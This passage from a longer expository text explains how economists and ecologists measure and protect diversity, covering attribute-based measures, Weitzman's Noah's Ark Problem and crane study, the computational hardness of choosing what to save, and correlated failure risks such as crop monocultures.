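If the planner keeps options because she may need them later, an attribute's weight can be the probability that she will need it multiplied by its value to her if she does. The figures below are invented to give the same weights as before.

| Attribute | Varieties | Chance of needing it | Worth if needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a rare beetle | A | 1% | 100 | 1 |
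| Ripens early | B | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Survives a harsh winter | A and B | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| Grows in standing water | C | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Keeps for years in storage | A, B and C | 50% | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the planner keeps some set of varieties S. If a need arises and at least one variety in S has the right attribute, she receives its worth. Otherwise she receives nothing for it. Before she knows which needs will arise, the average benefit from attribute k is therefore p(k) × w(k) if S has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, where p(k) is the chance of needing it and w(k) is its worth. Adding up over all attributes gives

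expected benefit of S = sum of p(k) × w(k) over all attributes k that S has = v(S).

The diversity of the set is now the expected value of being able to choose from it later. The planner expects a value of 10 if she keeps all three varieties and 5 if she must commit to one today, so keeping all three gains her 5 before upkeep costs. This calculation holds even if the needs are connected, as a harsh winter and a flood might be, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. Nehring and Puppe note that their model allows diversity to be interpreted this way, and the sum has the same form as Kreps's formula for valuing a menu.

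The planner has to recognise a need when it arises and know which variety meets it. The benefits also have to be additive. If early ripening and resistance to the beetle were two ways of saving the same harvest, counting both in full would overstate the value of keeping A and B. She could avoid this by treating "saves that harvest" as a single attribute that both varieties have.

Thinking in terms of attributes explains why an added option usually contributes less to a larger set. On its own, B contributes 5. If the planner already has C, she has grain that stores well, so B adds 4. If she has A and C, she also has a variety that survives harsh winters, so B adds only the 1 for ripening early. A new option contributes the total weight of its attributes that the existing set lacks. Enlarging the set never increases the number of missing attributes, and no weight is negative, so the contribution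 can only stay the same or fall. Mathematicians call this property submodularity.

This rule depends on one holder of an attribute being enough. Two options that are useful only together, like a flower and its sole pollinator, break the rule because each adds more once the other is there. Nehring and Puppe deal with dependence between species separately, through each species' chance of survival, as do Solow and Polasky. The sum also adds nothing for a second holder of an attribute, so losing A lowers it by only 1. That is correct if B is certain to survive. If B might fail, A is worth more because it is also a spare source of winter hardiness.

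### The effective number of options

Solow and Polasky also start from future needs, but their planner doesn't know which options will meet them. In their example, the need is a cure for a disease. Each species has the same unknown probability p of providing the cure, and finding several cures is no better than finding one. If one species provides the cure, similar species are more likely to provide it too. A function f turns the distance between two species into a similarity, which is 1 for identical species and falls towards 0 as they become more different.

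They arrange these similarities in a square table F, with a row and a column for each species, and define

V(S) = the sum of all the entries in the inverse of F.

For two species with similarity f, the table has 1s on the diagonal and f in the other two places. Its inverse has 1/(1 − f²) on the diagonal and −f/(1 − f²) elsewhere. The entries add up to (2 − 2f)/(1 − f²), which simplifies to

V = 2/(1 + f).

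V falls from 2 when the two species have nothing in common (f = 0) to 1 when they are copies of each other (f = 1), and is about 1.33 when f is one half. Solow and Polasky therefore interpret V as the effective number of species.

This number sets a minimum on the chance that at least one species provides the cure. From Solow and Polasky's derivation, the minimum is pV/(1 − p + pV). For the earlier pair of experimental treatments, each with a 40% chance of success, the minimum equals the true chance of 40% if they are copies. If they are independent, the minimum is 57% and the true chance is 64%. Solow and Polasky use a minimum because the similarity of each pair doesn't generally determine the exact chance for a set of more than two. They say it would be useful to know how close the minimum usually is to the true chance.

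If we apply the measure to the wheat and rice with f = e^(−d/2), so that similarity falls by about 39% with each unit of distance, the three varieties have an effective number of 1.95. Removing A lowers it to 1.76, and removing C lowers it to 1.24. C is still much more distinctive than A, although these figures are on a different scale from Weitzman's.

According to Solow and Polasky, the measure's main disadvantage is that it requires knowing f. They also found that for some choices of f, making two species more similar can increase V. They suspected that this never happens with exponential functions like the one above, but proved it only for three species. Nehring and Puppe doubt that the measure usually fits their attribute model.

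### When shares matter

None of these measures depends on how much of each option there is. A single seed of C in a vault counts as much as a million fields of it. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to keep C available, since she can grow more. But these measures would poorly describe what people are eating, or a monoculture, where most users depend on the same option.

Ecologists often use measures of shares instead. If p(x) is the share of type x, one large family of them has the form

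h = (sum over types x of p(x)^α)^(1/(1−α)).

The number α determines how much weight the common types get. When α is 0, h is the number of types. When α is 2, h is 1 divided by the probability that two random draws are of the same type. As α grows without limit, h approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

| Shares | α = 0 | α = 2 | Very large α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
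| 50%, 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The population with three types is more diverse than the one with two at low values of α, but less diverse at high values. Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has explained what α represents in the world or why an analyst should choose one value over another. These measures also treat any two types as completely different. Bervoets and Gravel observe that, by these measures, a world split equally between two species of fly is as diverse as one split equally between chimpanzees and seahorses.

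If a planner keeps adding copies of A, diversity measured by attributes never falls, but diversity measured by shares eventually does, because A comes to make up nearly the whole population. Attribute measures are therefore useful for checking whether an option still exists, while share measures are needed to estimate how many people would suffer if it failed.

### The diversity of preferences

In *Preference diversity*, Ammann and Puppe (2025) apply the attribute approach to committees. They describe each member by her ranking of a list of alternatives, so a committee's diversity is the diversity of a set of rankings. In the plurality model, the attributes are members' first choices. In the Condorcet model, they are pairwise comparisons, such as ranking b above a.

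Suppose three members rank the alternatives a, b and c in the following orders, and a fourth person applies to join.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | a | b |
| Applicant | c | b | a |

The applicant adds no diversity in the plurality model, because member 3 already puts c first. In the Condorcet model she does, because she prefers b to a and all the existing members prefer a to b. If every attribute has a weight of 1, the committee's diversity stays at 2 in the plurality model but rises from 5 to 6 in the Condorcet model. Ammann and Puppe find it counterintuitive to say that she adds no diversity.

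But the Condorcet model can be too easy to satisfy. Two members with opposite rankings cover every possible pairwise comparison, however many alternatives they rank. Ammann and Puppe therefore examine eight models in all, including one whose attributes are the positions of the alternatives, such as ranking b second.

They also reject measuring a committee's diversity by its number of Pareto optimal alternatives, though this number tends to be higher when members disagree more. An alternative is Pareto optimal if no other alternative ranks above it on every member's list. Suppose member 1 ranks the alternatives a, b, c and member 2 ranks them a, c, b. If member 1 is the only member, only a is Pareto optimal, and adding member 2 doesn't change that. But if member 1 already has a colleague who ranks them b, c, a, then a and b are both Pareto optimal, and adding member 2 makes c Pareto optimal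 too. Member 2 adds more to the larger committee than to the smaller one, so no attributes with positive weights can produce this count.

The approach could also cover value specifications that rank outcomes. Its most serious limitation, which Ammann and Puppe acknowledge, is that it ignores how many people hold each ranking. By this measure, a committee split 99 to 1 between two rankings is as diverse as one split evenly between them. This makes sense if the purpose is to include every view, but it is little help in predicting which views would win a vote.

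### When measures disagree

Different measures can rank the same sets in opposite orders. Solow and Polasky tested their measure on 26 kinds of plant, using existing distances based on 96 characteristics. They compared a set of three very different plants with a set of nine similar ones. To turn a distance d into a similarity, they used e^(−θd), where a larger θ makes similarity fall faster with distance.

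| Set | Weitzman's measure | Effective number, θ = 0.1 | Effective number, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dissimilar plants | 38.82 | 2.32 | 3.00 |
| Nine similar plants | 25.81 | 1.50 | 3.66 |

Weitzman's measure favours the three dissimilar plants, and so does the effective number when θ is 0.1. When θ is 0.5, the effective number is higher for the nine similar plants. The three dissimilar plants already count as fully independent and can't score more than 3, while the differences among the other nine now count for more. To choose between the sets, a planner would have to know how quickly the chance of sharing a useful compound falls as plants become less alike.

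*An axiomatic approach to diversity* (Dowden, 2011) describes another conflict. Two species are 21 apart on an evolutionary tree, and a planner can add one more. The first candidate is 2 from one of them and 21 from the other. The second lies between them, 8 from one and 13 from the other. Many biologists measure diversity with phylogenetic diversity, the total length of the branches connecting the species.

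| Species added | Phylogenetic diversity | Weitzman's measure |
|---|---|---|
| The close relative | 22 | 23 |
| The species in between | 21 | 29 |

The species in between adds nothing to phylogenetic diversity, because it sits on the path that already joins the other two. Dowden finds this counterintuitive, since the middle species is very different from both. A planner who cares about features might be less troubled, because a species partway along a line of descent may have few features that aren't found in the species at either end.

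Dowden also separates the diversity of organisms from the diversity of their features. Suppose one organism has features 1 to 5, a second has features 1 to 4 and feature 6, and a third has only feature 1. The first and third organisms look like the more diverse pair, because they differ in four features, while the first and second differ in only two. But the first and second have six features between them, while the first and third have only five, because the third adds no feature that the first lacks. A planner who wants to keep as many features as possible should therefore choose the first and second.

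Dowden lists four conditions that a measure of diversity should meet. Adding something new to a set should always increase its diversity, and so should increasing the distances between its members. Tiny changes in distance should have only tiny effects, and changing the unit of distance should not change the ranking of sets. He reports that every measure he found in the literature failed at least one of the first two conditions, and he constructs new ones that meet all four. Some of these still gave counterintuitive results, so he tried adding a condition that a new member should add more diversity if it is equally far from all the existing members. The strong form of this condition contradicts the others.

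### How exact do the numbers have to be?

Bervoets and Gravel doubt that anybody can supply the distances and weights that these measures require. Most biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee and a bee are less alike than a trout and a salmon, but they are unlikely to agree that the distance between the first pair is exactly twice as large. Bervoets and Gravel therefore use only the order of the distances. They prove that three conditions lead to a single rule, the maxi-max criterion, which compares sets by the distance between their two most dissimilar members.

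Bervoets and Gravel illustrate the rule with ways of travelling between two cities. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar pair, then having only those two options is as diverse as also having a bicycle and a car. They admit that this is the rule's biggest weakness. It follows from their third condition, which requires that if one set is at least as diverse as any two of three separate groups combined, it is also at least as diverse as all three combined. Anyone who thinks many moderate differences can add up to more than one large difference will reject that condition.

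Some decisions need only the order of the distances. If the planner has to give up A, B or C, and all three cost the same to keep, she should give up one of the wheats, because A and B are closer to each other than either is to C. If the costs differ, she also needs to know the size of the distances. At a distance of 4, C contributes four times as much as A, which could justify paying up to four times as much for it. At a distance of 2, it contributes only twice as much, although the order of the distances is the same.

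The order of the distances isn't enough to compare sets of different sizes either. If each option alone has a diversity of 5 on Weitzman's measure, two options that are 5 apart have a diversity of 5 + 5 = 10. Three options that are all t apart have a diversity of 5 + 2t, so they are more diverse than the pair if t is more than 2.5. A planner who knows only that t is less than 5 can't tell which set is more diverse. The maxi-max criterion always picks the pair, even when the three are more diverse.

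But she doesn't need an exact value for t. If her best estimate is 4, the three options still rank higher even if the true distance is a third smaller. She doesn't need a particular unit of distance either, because multiplying every distance by the same number leaves Weitzman's ranking unchanged. The effective number does depend on the unit, since multiplying every distance by 5 has the same effect as raising θ from 0.1 to 0.5, which reversed the ranking of the plants. Bervoets and Gravel's objection is therefore strongest when a small error would change the decision, which a planner can check by trying other plausible numbers.

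Attribute weights are harder to estimate because there can be so many. With n options there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for each group of options that might have something in common. For the fifteen species of crane, that means 32,767 weights but only 105 pairwise distances. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number of weights by deciding in advance which kinds of attribute can matter. If only the groups in a biological classification count, the attributes are nested, and the distances and the values of the single species together determine all the weights. Adding "lives in the ocean" breaks the nesting, because whales share it with sharks but not with rhinoceroses, their fellow mammals. The same information is still sufficient, because the animals can be placed on a line in the order rhinoceros, whale, shark, so that each shared attribute covers neighbours.

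Better data won't settle every disagreement about weights. Ammann and Puppe compare two committees, one with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, and another with the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a. The first covers all six pairwise comparisons but only five different positions, because both members put b second. The second covers all six positions but only five comparisons, because both members put b above c. People who know all four rankings can still disagree about which committee is more diverse, because the answer depends on whether comparisons or positions matter more.

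## Which options should be protected when not all can be?

Even with a diversity function, planners can usually only pay to improve some options' chances of survival, rather than choose exactly which ones survive. In "The Noah's Ark Problem", Weitzman works out how to spend a limited budget on those improvements.

Each option has a lowest and a highest possible survival probability. Hartmann and Steel (2006), in *Maximizing Phylogenetic Diversity in Biodiversity Conservation*, call these *a* and *b*. An option that gets no money survives with probability *a*. Full protection costs *c* and raises the probability to *b*, and half the money buys half the improvement. Total spending can't exceed the budget, *B*. Within these limits, the planner maximises

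expected diversity + expected direct utility.

Direct utility means an option's benefits apart from diversity. Expected diversity is the average diversity of the surviving options, with each possible set of survivors weighted by its probability.

Attributes make this average easier to calculate. One surviving holder is enough to preserve an attribute, so if options survive or fail independently,

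expected diversity = sum over attributes of weight × (1 − chance that every holder disappears).

Hartmann and Steel use the same formula for evolutionary trees, where a branch survives as long as any species descended from it does. Suppose the two wheats from the earlier example each have a 50% chance of surviving and the rice has an 80% chance. Winter hardiness, which only the wheats have, has a weight of 3 and a 75% chance of surviving, so it contributes 2.25 to the expected diversity. Adding the other four attributes brings the total to 7.4, compared with 10 if all three crops were certain to survive.

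### The ranking rule

Marginal Revolution quotes Weitzman's description of Noah as "a practical outdoors man", who wants a list from which he can check off one species at a time. Ideally, the list would be the same whatever the size of the ark. Weitzman's answer is to give each option a score,

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C,

and to board the options with the highest scores until the budget runs out.

D is an option's distinctiveness, averaged over which of the other options survive. Only the first wheat resists a rare beetle, and this trait has a weight of 1. Its winter hardiness has a weight of 3, but losing the first wheat would eliminate that trait only if the second wheat also dies, which has a 50% chance. Its ability to keep in storage has a weight of 1 and would be lost only if both other crops also die, which has a 10% chance. The first wheat's D is therefore 1 + (3 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.1) = 2.6.

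U is direct utility. The formula gives D and U equal weight (University of Texas at Austin, 2014), so the planner has to measure them in the same units, for example by putting a dollar value on a given amount of genetic difference. ΔP is the increase in survival probability from full protection, *b* − *a*, and C is the cost of that protection. ΔP/C is the increase in survival probability per dollar.

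The following table uses invented utilities and costs.

| Crop | D | U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wheat | 2.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Second wheat | 2.6 | 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Rice | 4.25 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.31 |

The first wheat has the highest score because protecting it is cheap and greatly improves its chances of survival, even though the rice is more distinctive and people prefer both other crops.

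The rule is an approximation because it calculates each option's distinctiveness once, before the planner protects anything. If she raises the first wheat's survival probability to 70%, the second wheat's distinctiveness falls from 2.6 to 1.96, because winter hardiness is now more likely to survive without it. *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) describes the rule as a first-order approximation, meaning that the rule replaces the curved relationship between survival probabilities and expected diversity with a straight line with the same slope at the starting point.

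The change in slope doesn't affect the order of the three crops here, but it can lead to a serious mistake when protection makes a big difference to survival. Suppose that crops survive only if they board, and that direct utility doesn't count. Each crop starts with a distinctiveness of 5, because no other crop is going to survive. If each wheat costs 4, the rice costs 5 and the budget is 9, each wheat scores 1.25 and the rice scores 1. The planner boards the two wheats and spends the last unit on a 20% chance of saving the rice, for an expected diversity of 6.8. She could have saved one wheat and the rice, for a diversity of 9.

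Courtois and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a planner can lose by using the rule. In their example with two species, the limit depends partly on how many genes the species share. Options with nothing in common never affect each other's distinctiveness, so the straight line is exact for them. The rule also works well when each project changes survival probabilities only slightly. In other cases, the planner can recalculate D after each choice. In the last example, recalculating after choosing the first wheat would lower the second wheat's score to 0.25 and the rice's only to 0.8, so she would choose the rice next.

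Courtois and colleagues report that New Zealand has changed how it allocates some conservation funding after this approach was applied. According to Hartmann and Steel, researchers have also used the model to plan how to conserve cattle breeds. By the early 1990s, The Nature Conservancy, an American conservation charity, had its own method, which combined the rarity of a species or community with its chance of surviving at a particular site. Weitzman argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, the charity's rankings roughly match the expected gain in biodiversity from protecting each site.

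### Why the best plan is uneven

Even for someone who values diversity, Weitzman proved that the best plan in the Noah's Ark Problem is "extreme", meaning that it gives full protection to some options and none to the rest. At most one option gets partial protection, because the budget may run out before that option is fully protected.

Suppose two related species each have 50 genes of their own and share another 50. Each has a 50% chance of surviving, and the planner can raise these chances by a total of 40 percentage points, split between the two species.

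| Survival probabilities | Chance of losing both | Expected number of genes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 9% | 115.5 |
| 80% and 60% | 8% | 116 |
| 90% and 50% | 5% | 117.5 |

The species' own genes contribute an average of 70 in every row, so the rows differ only because of the shared genes, which disappear only if both species do. As the planner makes one species safer, the shared genes become more likely to survive in it, so protecting the other species matters less. The planner then has even more reason to move the next dollar to the safer species too.

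Marginal Revolution discusses a starker case of Weitzman's, in which one species has a 99% chance of surviving and the other has a 1% chance. The planner can raise either chance by one percentage point for the same price. With the same numbers of genes as before, helping the safe species saves an average of 0.995 more genes, while helping the endangered one saves 0.505. The safe species will almost certainly survive and preserve the shared genes, so protecting the endangered species mostly protects the genes that it alone has.

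A good summary is that the planner should fully protect one of two similar options before she half-protects both. Marginal Revolution concludes instead that putting all one's eggs in one basket is a good way to save species, which is a little misleading because the favoured group may contain many species that may be very different from each other. In the example where crops survived only if they boarded, the best plan was to save one wheat and the rice. The options she leaves behind also keep whatever chance of survival they had without her.

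The result depends on survival probability rising in proportion to spending. Courtois and colleagues warn that it may fail if each further improvement costs more than the last, and they cite evidence that this happens with threatened Australian birds as their risk of extinction approaches zero. If each payment halves a species' remaining risk, and the planner can afford two payments for the species in the table, giving both to one species produces survival probabilities of 87.5% and 50%. Giving one to each produces 75% and 75%. The chance of losing both species is 6.25% either way, so the shared genes are equally safe, but spreading the money is better because it saves more of the other genes on average. Shamir (2011), in *An Interior Optimal Species Preservation Policy*, found that the best plan may also be less extreme when one species needs another to survive.

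The best plan also depends on the planner's goal. Weitzman's objective is an average, so a gain of ten genes offsets an equally likely loss of ten. Hartmann and Steel suggest instead maximising the chance that diversity stays above some level. In the table, a planner who needs at least 100 genes should choose the most uneven plan, because it gives her a 95% chance of saving at least one species, compared with 91% for the even plan. If she needs all 150 genes, she should choose the even plan, because it gives her a 49% chance of saving both species, compared with 45% for the uneven one.

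### Fifteen species of crane

In a 1993 study, Weitzman applied these ideas to the fifteen species of crane by combining the experts' fifty-year extinction estimates with the table of genetic distances. Each species might survive or disappear, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sets of survivors. He used a computer to calculate the diversity of each set with his recursion and weight it by the set's probability, assuming that the species' fates were independent. He repeated this for later fifty-year periods, discounting future diversity by 2.5% a year. He reports that discount rates between 1% and 5% lead to much the same conclusions.

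He then calculated each species' marginal diversity, which is how much expected diversity would rise if the species became slightly more likely to survive, and scaled the fifteen figures to add up to 100. Marginal diversity serves as D in the ranking rule. The table's last column gives what he calls conservation potential, which is proportional to the gain from making a species completely safe. These figures also add up to 100.

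| Crane | Chance of extinction in 50 years | Marginal diversity | Conservation potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 6% | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Sandhill | 1% | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Siberian | 35% | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Black crowned | 19% | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 35% | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Red-crowned | 29% | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Eurasian | 2% | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The sandhill crane is the safest of the fifteen crane species, but its marginal diversity is the second highest, about two and a half times that of the whooping crane. Raising the sandhill crane's survival probability by one point therefore does more for diversity than raising the whooping crane's by the same amount. The sandhill crane's closest relative is at a genetic distance of 114, while the whooping crane is only 29 from the Eurasian crane, which is very likely to survive. If the whooping crane died out, much of its genetic heritage would probably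 survive in its relatives.

The whooping crane belongs to a group of five closely related species, several of which live in rich countries that have spent heavily on them. Weitzman says this is arguably as it should be, but he concludes that the group isn't the main problem for the diversity of cranes worldwide. The Siberian crane has by far the highest conservation potential, because it is in great danger and has no close relatives. The white-naped, wattled, black crowned and whooping cranes come next, with scores between 10 and 14.

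These results depend on rough inputs. Weitzman couldn't be sure where the wattled, Siberian and sandhill cranes belong on the evolutionary tree, and small errors in the data could change their positions. He argues that this doesn't matter much for conservation, because all three are far from their nearest relatives wherever they belong. He thinks the general picture would hold despite moderate errors, but he doesn't claim the same for every number.

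### Should the most endangered come first?

The two crowned cranes are a distance of 86 from each other and at least 336 from every other crane. Weitzman asks what would happen if a planner moved one percentage point of survival probability from the black crowned crane, the more endangered of the two, to the grey.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black crowned crane dies out | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Grey crowned crane dies out | 0.06 | 0.05 |
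| Both survive | 0.7614 | 0.7600 |
| Exactly one survives | 0.2272 | 0.2300 |
| Both die out | 0.0114 | 0.0100 |

The average number of surviving species stays the same. The chance of keeping both species falls by 0.0014, and the chance of losing both falls by the same amount. If one crowned crane dies out, diversity falls by only about 86, because its close relative is still there. If the other then dies out too, diversity falls by at least another 336, because an entire lineage has ended. Making the endangered species more endangered therefore increases expected diversity.

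This happens whenever the planner moves survival probability from the more endangered of two species to the safer one. If their chances of extinction are *q* and *r*, with *q* larger, moving an amount *t* changes the chance of losing both from *qr* to

(*q* + *t*)(*r* − *t*) = *qr* − *t*(*q* − *r*) − *t*².

Both terms after *qr* reduce it. Weitzman adds that the effect is stronger over longer periods, because the more endangered species is unlikely to last as long anyway.

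The crowned cranes are an unusually neat example, partly because of how Weitzman built his data. The biologist Carey Krajewski had measured few of the black crowned crane's distances, so Weitzman estimated most of them from the grey crowned crane's, which made the two species nearly interchangeable in the data. He found that other ways of filling the gaps made no substantial difference to his main results.

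Weitzman uses the case to criticise policies such as the US Endangered Species Act, which he thinks tend to protect a species only when it is almost extinct, and then with little regard for cost. It may be much cheaper to keep threatened species from becoming endangered. He admits that this view is "coldly technocratic" and that dramatic rescues may have other benefits, such as raising public awareness.

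But the crowned-crane result assumes that a point of survival probability costs the same for both species. Weitzman thinks it is more realistic to expect a point to cost less for a species with a higher extinction risk. The grey crowned crane's marginal diversity is about 1.6 times the black crowned crane's, so the planner should help the black crowned crane instead if a point costs more than about 1.6 times as much for the grey crowned crane.

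Suppose the same sum of money would cut either species' extinction risk by a tenth. It could lower the black crowned crane's risk from 19% to 17.1%, or the grey crowned crane's from 6% to 5.4%. Either choice reduces the chance of losing both to 1.026%, but helping the black crowned crane adds 1.9 percentage points of survival probability rather than 0.6, so the more endangered species is now the better investment. In this situation, planners should compare conservation potential rather than marginal diversity. The whooping crane's conservation potential is more than ten times the sandhill crane's.

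Urgency can be another reason to start with the most endangered species. Weitzman's planner decides once how to spend her whole budget, whereas real planners often get new money every year and can help a safe species later. Schestag (2025), in *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?*, studies a version of the problem in which each species has a deadline, after which nobody can save it. Suppose one team needs a year to rescue each species, and one species will be gone after a year and another after two. The team can save both by starting with the more urgent one, but if it starts with the other because that one is more distinctive, it will lose the urgent one.

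A species therefore shouldn't come first just because it is safe or just because it is endangered. Weitzman recommends comparing the expected gain in diversity per dollar, and dividing the money so that the last dollar spent on each species adds the same expected diversity. He couldn't do this for the cranes because there were only crude estimates of what it would cost to make each species safer.

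### Why the best plan can be hard to find

A planner who knew every cost and probability would still have to find the best set of options to protect. With fifteen species, she could check all 32,768 possible sets. With fifty, there are more than a quadrillion, and Hartmann and Steel say that checking every set becomes impractical beyond a few dozen species.

A greedy method avoids most of this work. The planner starts with no options protected and adds whichever one increases expected diversity most for its cost. She then recalculates the benefit of each remaining option and repeats until the money runs out. She never removes an option she has chosen.

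When all species cost the same to protect and survive only if protected, the greedy method always finds the set with the greatest phylogenetic diversity. Schestag credits the proofs to Mike Steel and to Fabio Pardi and Nick Goldman, who published them independently in 2005. *Parameterized Algorithms for Diversity of Networks with Ecological Dependencies* (2025) notes that computers can solve even large problems of this kind within seconds.

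Hartmann and Steel prove that the method remains exact in some more realistic cases. Species may have different chances of surviving without protection if they all cost the same to protect and protection reduces each one's risk of extinction by the same fraction. Costs may differ if species survive only when protected, the planner can partly fund the last species chosen, and the tree is ultrametric, meaning that every species is equally far from the root.

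Unequal costs complicate the choice when the planner must fund each species fully or not at all. Suppose the budget is 10 and each of three unrelated species survives only if it is funded.

| Species | Cost | Diversity | Diversity per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 7 | 1.17 |
| Y | 5 | 5.5 | 1.10 |
| Z | 5 | 5.5 | 1.10 |

The greedy method chooses X, which leaves too little money for either of the others, so the total is 7. Y and Z together fit the budget exactly and are worth 11. If the planner could spend the remaining 4 on an 80% chance of saving Y, the greedy method would have a higher expected total, 11.4.

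This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that isn't too heavy to carry. *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of the Generalized Noah's Ark Problem* (Komusiewicz and Schestag, 2023) describes how to turn any knapsack problem into a Noah's Ark Problem. Each item becomes a species with no close relatives. Its weight becomes the cost of saving the species, and its value becomes the length of the species' branch on the evolutionary tree. A fast method for every Noah's Ark Problem would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly too. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all cases of it would also provide fast methods for a huge number of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

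Schestag proves that the problem is still NP-hard when every species costs the same to protect but protection works better for some than for others. This is true even if no species can survive without protection.

For example, suppose three related species, X, Y and Z, share a branch of length 4. X also has its own branch of length 1 and is certain to survive if protected. Y and Z each have their own branch of length 2 and an 80% chance of surviving if protected.

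| Species boarded | Calculation | Expected diversity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| Y or Z | 0.8 × (4 + 2) | 4.8 |
| X and either Y or Z | 4 + 1 + (0.8 × 2) | 6.6 |
| Y and Z | (0.96 × 4) + (0.8 × 2) + (0.8 × 2) | 7.04 |

If the ark has one place, X should get it, because it is the most reliable way to preserve the shared branch. If there are two places, Y and Z should get them, because together they have a 96% chance of preserving the shared branch and they add more of their own. The greedy method boards X first and can't remove it later. Hartmann and Steel give a similar example. So Noah can't always have the list he wanted, in an order that is right for every size of ark.

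NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and planners can often solve the problems they actually face. Komusiewicz and Schestag cite a method for the case where costs are whole numbers and a species survives if and only if it is protected. The number of steps grows with the number of species times the square of the budget. For fifty species and a budget of 1,000 units, that is on the order of 50 million steps, which a computer can easily handle.

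The calculation takes much longer when survival is uncertain. Schestag gives a method that is practical when only a few different survival probabilities occur. If every species has a 20% chance of surviving without protection and an 80% chance with it, the calculation for the same fifty species and budget takes on the order of 5 billion steps. With four different probabilities, it takes tens of quadrillions.

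A planner can also settle for a plan that is nearly the best. Hickey, Carmi and colleagues (2008), in *NAPX*, give a method for choosing how close the plan must come to the best possible expected diversity. The calculation takes longer for closer plans.

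## What changes when options fail together or the odds are unknown?

Weitzman's crane calculations assume that species survive or die out independently and that the planner knows each one's chances. Often neither is true.

Suppose two seed collections each have a 0.8 chance of surviving. If they are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so at least one survives with probability 0.96. But if both are in the same building, a fire could destroy them together. Suppose this common shock has a probability of 0.1 and the collections are otherwise independent. For each collection still to have a 0.8 chance overall, it must survive with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889, when there is no fire. The chance that at least one survives is then

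0.9 × (1 − 0.111²) = 0.889.

| Collections kept | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| Two, independent | 0.960 |
| Two in the same building | 0.889 |
| Three in the same building | 0.899 |
| Two in the same building and one elsewhere | 0.978 |

If the planner keeps every collection in that building, the chance that at least one survives can't rise above 0.9, however many she has. Keeping one there and one elsewhere would make it 0.96. She could also make the building safer. Halving the risk of fire would raise the chance for two collections in the building from 0.889 to 0.938, a bigger gain than adding a third collection there.

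The average number of surviving collections is 1.6 with or without the common shock. The shock makes it more likely that neither survives, but also that both do (0.711 rather than 0.64). A planner who needs both, because they are useful only together, is therefore better off when they share a risk, as long as each one's chance of survival stays the same.

A planner can't work out how often options fail together from each option's chance of survival. If two options each have a 0.8 chance, the chance that at least one survives ranges from 0.8, if they always fail together, to 1, if they never do. In the earlier example with two wheats and a rice, expected diversity was 7.4. If the two wheats always lived or died together, it would be 6.6, although no crop would be more likely to die. The planner has to look for causes that could affect both options, such as a shared building, a shared pest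 or, for AI models, a shared error.

### A crop that attracts its own diseases

The chance of a fire did not depend on how many collections were in the building. *Economic Profitability Versus Ecological Entropy* (Weitzman, 2000) examines a risk that grows as more people choose the same option. Ecologists have found that larger islands tend to have more species, and Weitzman treats a crop as an island for the parasites that live on it. The more of one variety farmers plant, the more strains of disease evolve to attack it.

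In his model, farmers plant *B* separate stands of a variety, and *S* strains of disease could kill it. Each strain has a small chance, ε, of destroying any particular stand. A stand therefore dies with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^S, and the variety becomes extinct if every stand dies:

chance of extinction = [1 − (1 − ε)^S]^B.

If *S* stays fixed, planting more makes extinction less likely, because the same strains have more stands to destroy. But after a delay, *S* rises to *kB*^z, where *k* and *z* are positive constants. For species on islands, *z* is typically about 0.24 to 0.34. The table below uses invented values of 10 for *k*, 0.3 for *z* and 5% for ε. Weitzman has a far lower ε in mind.

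| Stands planted | Strains in the long run | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 79 | Less than 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 158 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 99% |

A very rare crop variety is vulnerable because there is so little of it to kill, and a very common one because so many diseases have adapted to it. Between these extremes, a variety is almost perfectly safe over a wide range, until its risk rises suddenly as it becomes more common. Because the diseases take time to evolve, farmers could plant far too much of one variety before anything went wrong. Weitzman doubts that this would make the food supply vanish one day, and thinks a gradual rise in spending on crop protection is more likely.

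A farmer has little reason to prevent this. With 10,000 stands in the table, planting one more raises the chance of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points. If each farmer has one stand, he gets all the profit from a new one but bears only about a ten-thousandth of the added risk. Farmers consider some effects of disease, such as the higher prices they could charge if another crop failed. But they ignore the risk their own planting creates for everyone else, much as fishermen in open waters ignore how their catch affects other boats. Weitzman's remedy is to tax crops that are too common and subsidize rare ones.

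He then asks how much of each crop society should grow. When ε is extremely small, he proves that the efficient shares maximise

(sum of τ × q over all crops) + λH, where H = −(sum of q × log q over all crops).

Here q is a crop's share of the total, τ is the profit from growing one more unit of it (ignoring the risk of extinction), and λ is the weight society gives to security. H is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all crops have equal shares. H is also the logarithm of the earlier share measure, h, as α approaches 1. This partly answers Nehring and Puppe's complaint that nobody had explained what α represents, since here one value of α follows from a model of how crops die.

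The solution is that each crop's share is proportional to e^(τ/λ). For example, suppose three crops have profits of 3, 1 and −2.

| Weight on security (λ) | Share of first crop | Share of second crop | Share of third crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% |
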